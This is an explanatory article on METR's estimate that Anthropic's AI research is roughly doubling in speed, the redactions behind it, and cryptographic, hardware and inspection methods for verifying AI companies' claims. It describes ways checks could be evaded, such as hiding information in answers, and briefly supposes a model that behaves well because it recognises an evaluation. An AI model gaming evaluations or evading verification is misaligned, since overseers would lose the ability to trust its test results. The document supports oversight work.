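METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR used about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mainly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

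The data covered models that Anthropic had not released, but METR saw only their test scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked to try the models nor got the chance. METR's estimate therefore depends on tests Anthropic ran. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

So Anthropic could have shaped all the evidence METR had. Faking it would have been hard, though, because the scores, the compute records and fifteen people's accounts would all have had to agree. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have wanted its progress to look faster or slower. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to show fast progress, but fast progress would also cross a threshold in its own safety policy.

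### How fast is "about twice as fast"?

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by ten points a year, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean they rose by nineteen points a year afterwards. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees got access.

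| Calculation | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution of task difficulty, and the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 depending on the assumption. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

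METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The tests are also increasingly limited, because Anthropic's models now do so well on many of them that a better model could score only a little higher.

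The overall judgement of about two therefore rests partly on other evidence, much of which the public can't see. The judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with it. It applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a gradable result, so it doesn't cover work such as deciding which experiment to run next. The summary at the top of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out this limit, so someone who reads only the summary would come away with a broader claim than METR made.

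METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

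The 80% matters because "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast because of AI" are different claims. Suppose the earlier rate was 1 and the current rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and AI would be multiplying Anthropic's progress by less than two:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Anyone can do this sum, but nobody outside can check the 80%.

### What Anthropic removed, and how METR marked the gaps

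Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR did both in a notice at the top of the report. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, but METR stated that the table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

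The gaps were larger than in METR's work earlier in the year. For the Frontier Risk Report on four companies, METR could tell readers that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. But the number of redactions can be a misleading measure of how much a company withholds, because the company can also leave evidence out without blacking out any text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

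METR wrote that in November much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, because the conclusion depends on how METR weighed the evidence, and another expert might have weighed it differently. Readers would lose little by trusting METR to read a single clear number correctly. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

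Readers also had reasons to want a second opinion on that judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down, and it had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither fact suggests the estimate is wrong, but both would matter less if outside scientists could examine the evidence themselves.

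### What an outsider can rebuild

The benchmark estimate is the easiest part to check. Anthropic publishes AECI scores in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests, but only as points on a chart. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read the scores off the chart and used them to predict how the models would do on one of METR's measures. Someone could fit a trend to the same points. But outsiders can't recalculate the scores, because the index is based partly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

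The scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations at its release, compared with 25 at earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that all the values on the new chart had changed slightly, so the consultant had to redo the calculation. Such changes make a chart a poor substitute for the underlying data.

Released models alone are not very strong evidence of a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at them could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and that its rate otherwise stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but the public cannot test those models.

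| METR's conclusion | What readers can work with | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Charted scores and the results of alternative analyses | Results on Anthropic's private benchmarks |
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast overall | The benchmark estimate | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
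| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Comments from staff and an informal poll | METR's main reasons |
| No clear bottleneck is about to stop it | The conclusion itself | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the unredacted version, so in November she had to reason from roughly the same information as the public. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working if METR's estimate was right.

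A model's abilities depend on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently the company's methods use that compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Call the overall acceleration *a*, the growth that comes from compute *c*, and the growth that used to come from better methods *s*. Then:

required speed-up in methods = a + (a − 1) × c/s

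When *a* is 2 and compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as methods, the answer is 2.5 to 3. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, their speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff had given a similar estimate of their own speed-up, about 12, in informal Slack polls.

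This is a reasonable way to test a conclusion when the evidence is hidden, but it can't establish much here. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The formula also gives very different answers across the range that METR considered possible. An overall acceleration of 1.3 would require researchers to be only 2 to 3 times faster, and an acceleration of 3 would require 16 to 25 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A poll result of 12 fits an overall acceleration of 2, but it would also fit many other values if staff misjudged their own speed.

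### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim.

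METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

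The public statement was accurate, since the central estimate and the indicator were both below two. But a reader could just as easily have assumed a figure of 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in this kind of measurement. METR's benchmark estimate, made a few months later with more data, had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's wording suggested that the company knew whether the true figure was above or below two.

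According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR was reviewing this August report when it judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

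At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already met it. Whether it had depends partly on the comparison period. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR used the rate over a fixed period, which may have been a slow one for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the acceleration look smaller.

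On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had seen a forecast for a future model, but Anthropic's redactions included details of forecasts. The public can't examine the expectations that led the company to conclude it had met its own threshold.

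### The compute check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities (work to make models more able). According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This does not show that the share going to safety was low. The check would have been difficult because safety work is hard to define, but the METR team was unusually well placed to try, since it was already inside the company and had access to figures on training compute.

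OpenAI's experience shows why an outside check would be useful. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be provided over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

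According to the same report, the team never had a clear definition of how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that it had not yet broken its promise. The public learned of the problem because former employees talked to a reporter. No outside evaluator had been keeping count. A company that makes such a pledge could at least publish the total the percentage is taken from, the period it covers, and the kinds of work that count.

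### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

In September, before METR had finished its work at Anthropic, Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could use the evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects several benefits from publishing evidence. AI companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it themselves, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, could take part in setting safety standards. The public could also tell good evaluators from bad ones more easily, since a careless or overly friendly investigation is hard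 to spot from its conclusion alone.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report supports the last point. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It also thought that the sample was too small, that the questions were not detailed enough, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR could make these ordinary scientific criticisms because it could see what Anthropic had done. Few people can see enough to criticize METR's November assessment in the same way.

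Anthropic defended the redactions in November and December, though not in direct reply to Cotra. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, says McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

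Anthropic and Cotra are partly talking about different information. Cotra's examples of what companies should learn from each other are practical safety problems, such as how to monitor a model, but an investigation into why research is speeding up will also uncover methods for speeding it up. If a METR report explained which technique had removed a bottleneck at Anthropic, a rival might copy it within weeks. People who think AI is already advancing too fast therefore have a reason to want the technique kept secret, whatever they think of Anthropic's profits. Cotra also accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions that protect intellectual property.

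The objection is weaker for broad summary figures. Suppose METR had published a rough range for how much faster Anthropic's methods were improving, without describing the methods. Rivals would have learned that much faster progress was possible, but they already knew that from METR's main conclusion. Readers could have seen whether the withheld evidence supported the same conclusion as the benchmarks. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding even this kind of figure, but it didn't give them in its brief public explanation.

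### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same reasons as before, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made them hard for outsiders to check, and was still weighing this trade-off.

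Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He also took White's explanation as a sign that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument about confidentiality. The committee doesn't build AI models, and sharing a trade secret in confidence does not normally end its legal protection. A leak is a more serious concern, because a committee has several members and staff, and politicians may want to publicly use what they learn. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report in a supervised room, without taking copies. They would also need expert advisers. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers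 were unsure how to interpret the evidence, MPs would struggle to do so alone.

White also mentioned in the letter that Dario Amodei had called for legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Someone outside the company would have to measure that speed. METR has shown that outsiders can do this at least roughly, but a regulator enforcing a limit would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic has refused to show the committee.

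Anthropic had six days left to respond as of 5 December. Whether the committee could force the company to hand over the report is a separate legal question. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full version too, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind's statements about whether AI is speeding up its research are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

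In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. Something may have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help that AI gives its developers. AI could also contribute more each year while overall progress stays steady, if other sources of progress are slowing. But the October statement was reassuring and the November one was good publicity for new products, so it would be useful to know which is closer to the truth.

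No outside evaluator appears to have checked either statement. Google gave METR information about the pace of its progress for the Frontier Risk Report, but that was in February and March, well before both statements. To check them now, an evaluator would need Google DeepMind's index scores for its unreleased models and the date each model became available to staff. Anthropic gave METR the same kind of information about its own models.

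## Can a company prove a claim without revealing its secrets?

Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's estimate because rivals could have learned from it. For some claims, a company could avoid this problem by using cryptography to prove them without showing the information behind them. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that such proofs are possible, but until recently the proofs were far too slow to use for a large AI model.

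Proofs that protect a company's secrets work best for the narrow claim that a particular answer came from a particular model. Customers usually can't check this today. A provider might quietly pass their questions to a cheaper model, and an evaluator who tested a model in September can't confirm that the public is using the same one in October.

### A fingerprint of the weights

The company starts by publishing a commitment, a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the model weights. Changing even one weight would give a different string, and nobody has a practical way to find another set of weights that gives the same one. Once the string is public, the company can't pass off a different model as the original.

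Hashing alone doesn't hide a secret that has only a few possible values. If a company committed to a test score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 numbers and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company attaches a long random number to the score before hashing and keeps that number secret.

A commitment proves little without some way to connect it to the model's answers. A zero-knowledge proof can make that connection without revealing the weights or requiring the customer to run the model, which would take a lot of expensive hardware.

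### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company says that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the work in the ordinary way takes 125 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

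A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only about 75 million multiplications because each step multiplies a table by a single column. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the company couldn't predict *r*.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to the whole run of a model:

1. The company publishes the fingerprint of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and records each step of the calculation.
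3. It commits to that record, so that it can't change the record later.
4. It hashes its own commitments to produce random challenges, which play the same part as *r*. It therefore can't know the questions until it has fixed the answers.
5. It answers the challenges, mixing in fresh random numbers that hide the weights but don't affect the check.
6. The customer's computer checks the result against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

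The random numbers mixed into the answers make the proof zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system for language models that lacks this protection, so each proof reveals a little information. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights of a closed model. A service that proved 10,000 answers a day would reach that number in two days, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

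### What FlashProve can do

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system for inference (running a trained model to get answers). Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, or weights.

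Preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer downloads about 6 megabytes once and then about 19 megabytes for each proof. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, with no GPU.

With FlashProve, a single Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Its proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, according to the Chinese journalist Sun Xiaowen (2026). The comparison exaggerates FlashProve's advantage because the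 earlier system ran on a much smaller machine and had a somewhat different task, but the improvement is still very large.

Part of the speed comes from Maverick's design. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active at a time. FlashProve has to prove only the work of the active experts. It also proves that the model used the right experts, without revealing which ones. A model that used all its parameters for every token would take far longer to prove.

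Sun reports that FlashProve takes about 58 seconds to produce a single proof and about 223 seconds to produce a batch of 24. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that batches of 64 are slightly faster per proof but unreliable on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### What each proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens a second includes the tokens in the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only the first token of the reply. That could reveal the use of a different model if the two models produced different first tokens, but it wouldn't detect changes to the rest of the reply. The researchers also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in time. Counting only reply tokens, the speed in that test was about 39 a second.

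The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which rules out most work with long documents or computer code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable says its own system can handle 16,000 tokens but describes its speed measurements as early results.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and commercial services usually pick one partly at random, which also makes their replies harder to prove. FlashProve's main test checked that the chosen token was the most probable one. To prove an ordinary chatbot reply, a provider would also have to show that it had picked the tokens fairly, perhaps by committing in advance to the random numbers it would use.

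Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that even a service that always picks the top-ranked token may not give the same answer twice. Small rounding differences can change which token ranks first. FlashProve avoids this by using whole-number arithmetic on a compressed copy of Maverick. But the team measured the resources normally needed to run the model using a version with a different number format. If a provider served one version and proved the other, some honest answers would fail the check.

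The customer's computer also needs the full input. Many companies add hidden instructions to a user's question before the model sees it, and a customer who doesn't have those instructions can't check the proof. The company would have to publish them or extend the system to keep them secret. FlashProve also doesn't hide the model's architecture, which is the way its parts fit together. That doesn't matter for Maverick, whose architecture is public, but Anthropic would have to reveal Claude's architecture to anyone who checked its proofs.

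Proofs arrive after the answer because customers don't want to wait a minute for a short reply. If an attacker has taken over the server, a customer may act on a harmful answer before the check fails.

The software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A mistake in the program that checks FlashProve's proofs could let a false claim through, which would hurt customers. The program that makes the proofs could leak the weights if it contains a mistake, and Lean doesn't cover that program, so an AI company has its own reason to be cautious about using FlashProve on a secret model.

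Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", which seems fair. FlashProve shows that some companies could afford to produce zero-knowledge proofs for a large model's answers, but it isn't ready for a commercial chatbot.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out a design for commercial services. The design gives every proof fresh masking, so making more proofs doesn't weaken the protection of the weights. It would need about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 64 with an extra table used in the proofs. A model the size of Maverick would therefore need roughly 13 to 26 terabytes, which is affordable for a company that already runs a data centre.

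### How many answers need a proof?

Proving every answer would multiply a company's chip bill by 70 or more. Spot checks are much cheaper. Suppose a company secretly sends 1% of its requests to a cheaper model. One random check has a 99% chance of missing this. The chance that 300 random checks catch at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed barely depends on how many answers the company gives in total, provided the checks are random. If the company substitutes 0.1% of answers, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000.

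The table estimates the cost for a service with ten million requests a day. It assumes a model like Maverick, requests that fill FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, and batches of 24.

| Answers proved each day | H100 time needed | Extra chip time | Substitution the checks would catch with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 46 minutes | 0.2–0.3% | 1% of answers |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 26 hours | 7–9.5% | 0.03% of answers |
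| 100,000 (1%) | 258 hours | 70–95% | 0.003% of answers |

Proving 1% of answers would therefore nearly double the company's chip time, while proving 0.1% would add less than a tenth. For most purposes, even 0.1% is more than enough. The table may also overstate the overhead for a service that writes long replies, because the team compared proving with the time a model takes to read a prompt, and writing usually takes more chip time per token than reading. Larger models and longer conversations could increase the overhead.

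Spot checks work only if the company can't predict or choose which answers the checker will pick. FlashProve's delay helps because the checker can pick answers after the company has sent them. The rules would also have to treat a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise, a company could blame a technical fault whenever the checker picked a substituted answer.

Random checks across a whole service can still miss a substitution aimed at one customer. If the company gave worse answers to a customer who made 500 of the ten million daily requests, 300 random checks would have about a 1.5% chance of catching any of those answers. That customer would do better to ask for proofs of its own answers.

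Rounding differences can also cause false alarms. If they made 1% of honest answers fail, 300 checks would produce about three failures even at a company that never cheated. By counting failures alone, the checker couldn't tell that company from one with a substitution rate of 1%, so the served and proved versions have to match very closely.

Other methods require less computation when a model's weights are public. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, working with the company LambdaClass, developed CommitLLM, in which the provider makes commitments while serving the model normally and answers an audit later. This avoids most of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires. A customer can use it to check whether a hosting company is really running Llama, but it doesn't solve the problem for a company with secret weights.

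### Linking a safety test to the product

A commitment could also settle whether the public is using the model an evaluator tested. The evaluator would publish the tested model's fingerprint with its results. Spot checks could show whether customers' answers came from weights with the same fingerprint. If the company updated the model, the fingerprint would change and everyone could see that the evaluation was out of date.

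*zkLLMPoT* (2026) goes further by proving the result of a test. The company commits to a version of its model before the auditor chooses the evaluation, then proves how the model performed without handing over the weights. Because the commitment comes first, the company can't train the model on the questions and present the retrained model as the original. The company would normally still see the questions when it ran them, as it does when evaluators use an API.

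These proofs cover the weights and the calculation, but they don't automatically cover the filters, tools and instructions that a company puts around a model. Those can determine whether the product is safe. A company could switch off a filter without changing the weights, and the fingerprint would stay the same.

### Trusting the chip

Attestation is faster because nobody has to prove the calculation. The chip maker puts a secret signing key inside each chip. When a server starts, the chip makes a fingerprint of the software it loads. A checker sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs both the number and the fingerprint. The checker uses the maker's public certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old signature.

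Attestation can also link an answer to a model if the approved software loads only weights that match a published commitment. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, says its Modelwrap system does this and lets customers check the weights on every request. This is Tinfoil's account of its own product, but it shows that attestation is already in commercial use. The model can run at close to its normal speed under attestation, so a company could use attestation for all of its answers and zero-knowledge proofs for a small sample.

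The drawback is that customers have to trust more people. The chip maker must design the chip correctly, protect the signing keys and refuse to help anyone cheat. Someone also has to read the approved software, because a chip will sign the fingerprint of any program, including one written to deceive.

Physical security is a bigger problem when an outsider is checking the company that owns the computers. Cloud customers mostly use attestation to protect their data from remote attackers or a curious administrator, but an AI company that wanted to deceive a regulator could have its own engineers work on the hardware in private for months. Researchers have defeated the protection on widely used processors by tampering with the equipment, and chip makers often don't promise to prevent such attacks. For a high-stakes claim, the outsider might therefore need seals, cameras or visits to the server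 hall, which would require some of the access that attestation seemed to make unnecessary.

It also matters who decides which software to trust. One Anthropic design for protecting customers' data and model weights leaves this decision to a keyserver, a computer that releases decryption keys only to approved systems. If Anthropic runs the keyserver, the design gives Anthropic confidence in its own servers but does little for anyone who distrusts the company. Outsiders would benefit more from the versions Anthropic says it is exploring, in which other parties check the code and run independent keyservers.

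### Proving how a company used its chips

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer. If a zero-knowledge proof of training took 72 times as much computation as the training itself, the chips that trained a model in one month would need six years to prove it. Most proposals therefore check samples of the training work.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested having AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, while the company kept records of its training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The company would then have to show that its declared runs had produced those fingerprints, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check. This could prove that the sampled chips had done declared work, assuming that the company can't tamper with the chips and that inspectors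 know where the chips are.

Later that year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed a way to check the records themselves, to see whether a company had really trained a model on the data it listed. Their method uses copies of the model saved at different points in training. A model tends to do especially well on examples it has just seen, so a checker can test whether each copy does better on the data the company says it had recently used. The checker can also repeat short stretches of training. In tests on fairly small language models, the method caught many ways of faking the records. But the checker has to see the training data and the weights, so a company would want the checking done in a secure place.

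Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered how governments might verify an international agreement on AI. They described six layers of verification that don't depend heavily on each other. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to get past all of them. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, the chance that all three missed it would be under 3%:

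0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

The layers wouldn't be fully independent, since a company that controlled the building might interfere with the chips and the monitoring devices together. The human layers are therefore valuable, because an engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it even if every device has failed. Baker and colleagues found that parts of the technology still needed to be built or tested against determined attackers.

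One monitoring idea is to attach a device to the network cables that records what goes in and out of a group of servers. A trusted computer then repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results. This could show that the servers were answering customers' questions and not training a new model. The check requires answers that a second computer can reproduce, so the rounding problem that affects FlashProve also matters here. Small differences between the results also let a dishonest operator hide information in answers that look normal. Software can remove most of these differences, with some loss of speed.

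In 2026, Amodo Design, a hardware company working on prototypes, divided the engineering for this approach into 17 areas and rated only four as active. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the field lacks people and a shared plan, and asks hardware and security experts to point out mistakes in the draft. No leading AI company appears to have tested such a system on one of its large training clusters, so it is hard to know how well it would work or how much it would slow training down.

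Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could help here too. A regulator might allow a company to use its chips for inference but not for training a more powerful model, and ask for proofs of the inference. Sun points out that the proofs would show that the inference had happened but couldn't rule out that the company was also training a model.

The regulator would have to account for nearly all the chip time. If a company explained 90% of a month's chip time in a building with 59,000 chips, roughly what an outsider might estimate for one at Abilene, about 4.2 million chip-hours would remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported that training the main version of its V3 model, released in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The unexplained time could therefore be enough to train a substantial model.

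### What the proofs leave out

These methods apply only to hardware the checker knows about. A company could prove every answer from one data centre and train a secret model in another. Satellite images might reveal a large undeclared site, but they wouldn't show a few thousand chips rented under another company's name. Chip makers' sales records and cloud companies' bills would be more useful for finding those chips, if someone could require the companies to share these documents.

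A valid proof also does not show that a model is safe. A company can commit to a dangerous model as easily as to a harmless one, and FlashProve would produce a valid proof that the dangerous model had written instructions for a weapon. Proving a test result does not make the test reliable. If the model behaved well because it recognised the evaluation, the proof would confirm the score without revealing the danger.

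The same problem affects claims about conduct. A company could commit to its computing records and prove that jobs labelled "safety" had used 20% of its compute, without revealing what any of the jobs were. But the proof would confirm only the addition, not that the jobs had been labelled honestly. In principle Anthropic could also prove that METR's calculation followed from hidden benchmark scores, but readers would still not know whether those were the right benchmarks.

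Companies may also choose to prove things that sound better than they are. For example, Anthropic proposes proving that a model spent at least a million tokens working on a software update and found no security flaw. This would show that the company had made an effort, which is more than customers usually learn. But the proof would be just as valid if the company had used a weak model or given it poor instructions. For the result to be much evidence that the update was secure, an independent evaluator would need to choose the model and the instructions.

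## How do inspectors in other fields enter secret sites?

Where cryptography can't verify a claim, someone may still have to inspect the site. Governments already send inspectors into chemical plants, drug factories, nuclear power stations and banks, all of which have secrets to protect, and some of the rules for these inspections are decades old.

### Managed access at a chemical site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 member countries. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the inspectors have to visit commercial factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a particular site.

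The convention protects secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that shield whatever is unrelated to the check. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its Verification Annex, allows the inspected country to:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive equipment, stores and displays
- log off computers and turn off devices that show data
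- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
- let inspectors into only a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms, which the inspectors choose
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Testing samples only for the presence of nerve agents protects a company's recipe, which a full analysis could reveal. Letting inspectors choose a limited number of rooms keeps most of the site private and still makes cheating risky. If inspectors pick ten of a site's 40 buildings at random, they have a 25% chance of entering the one that hides a weapons laboratory. If four buildings are involved, they have a 70% chance of entering at least one.

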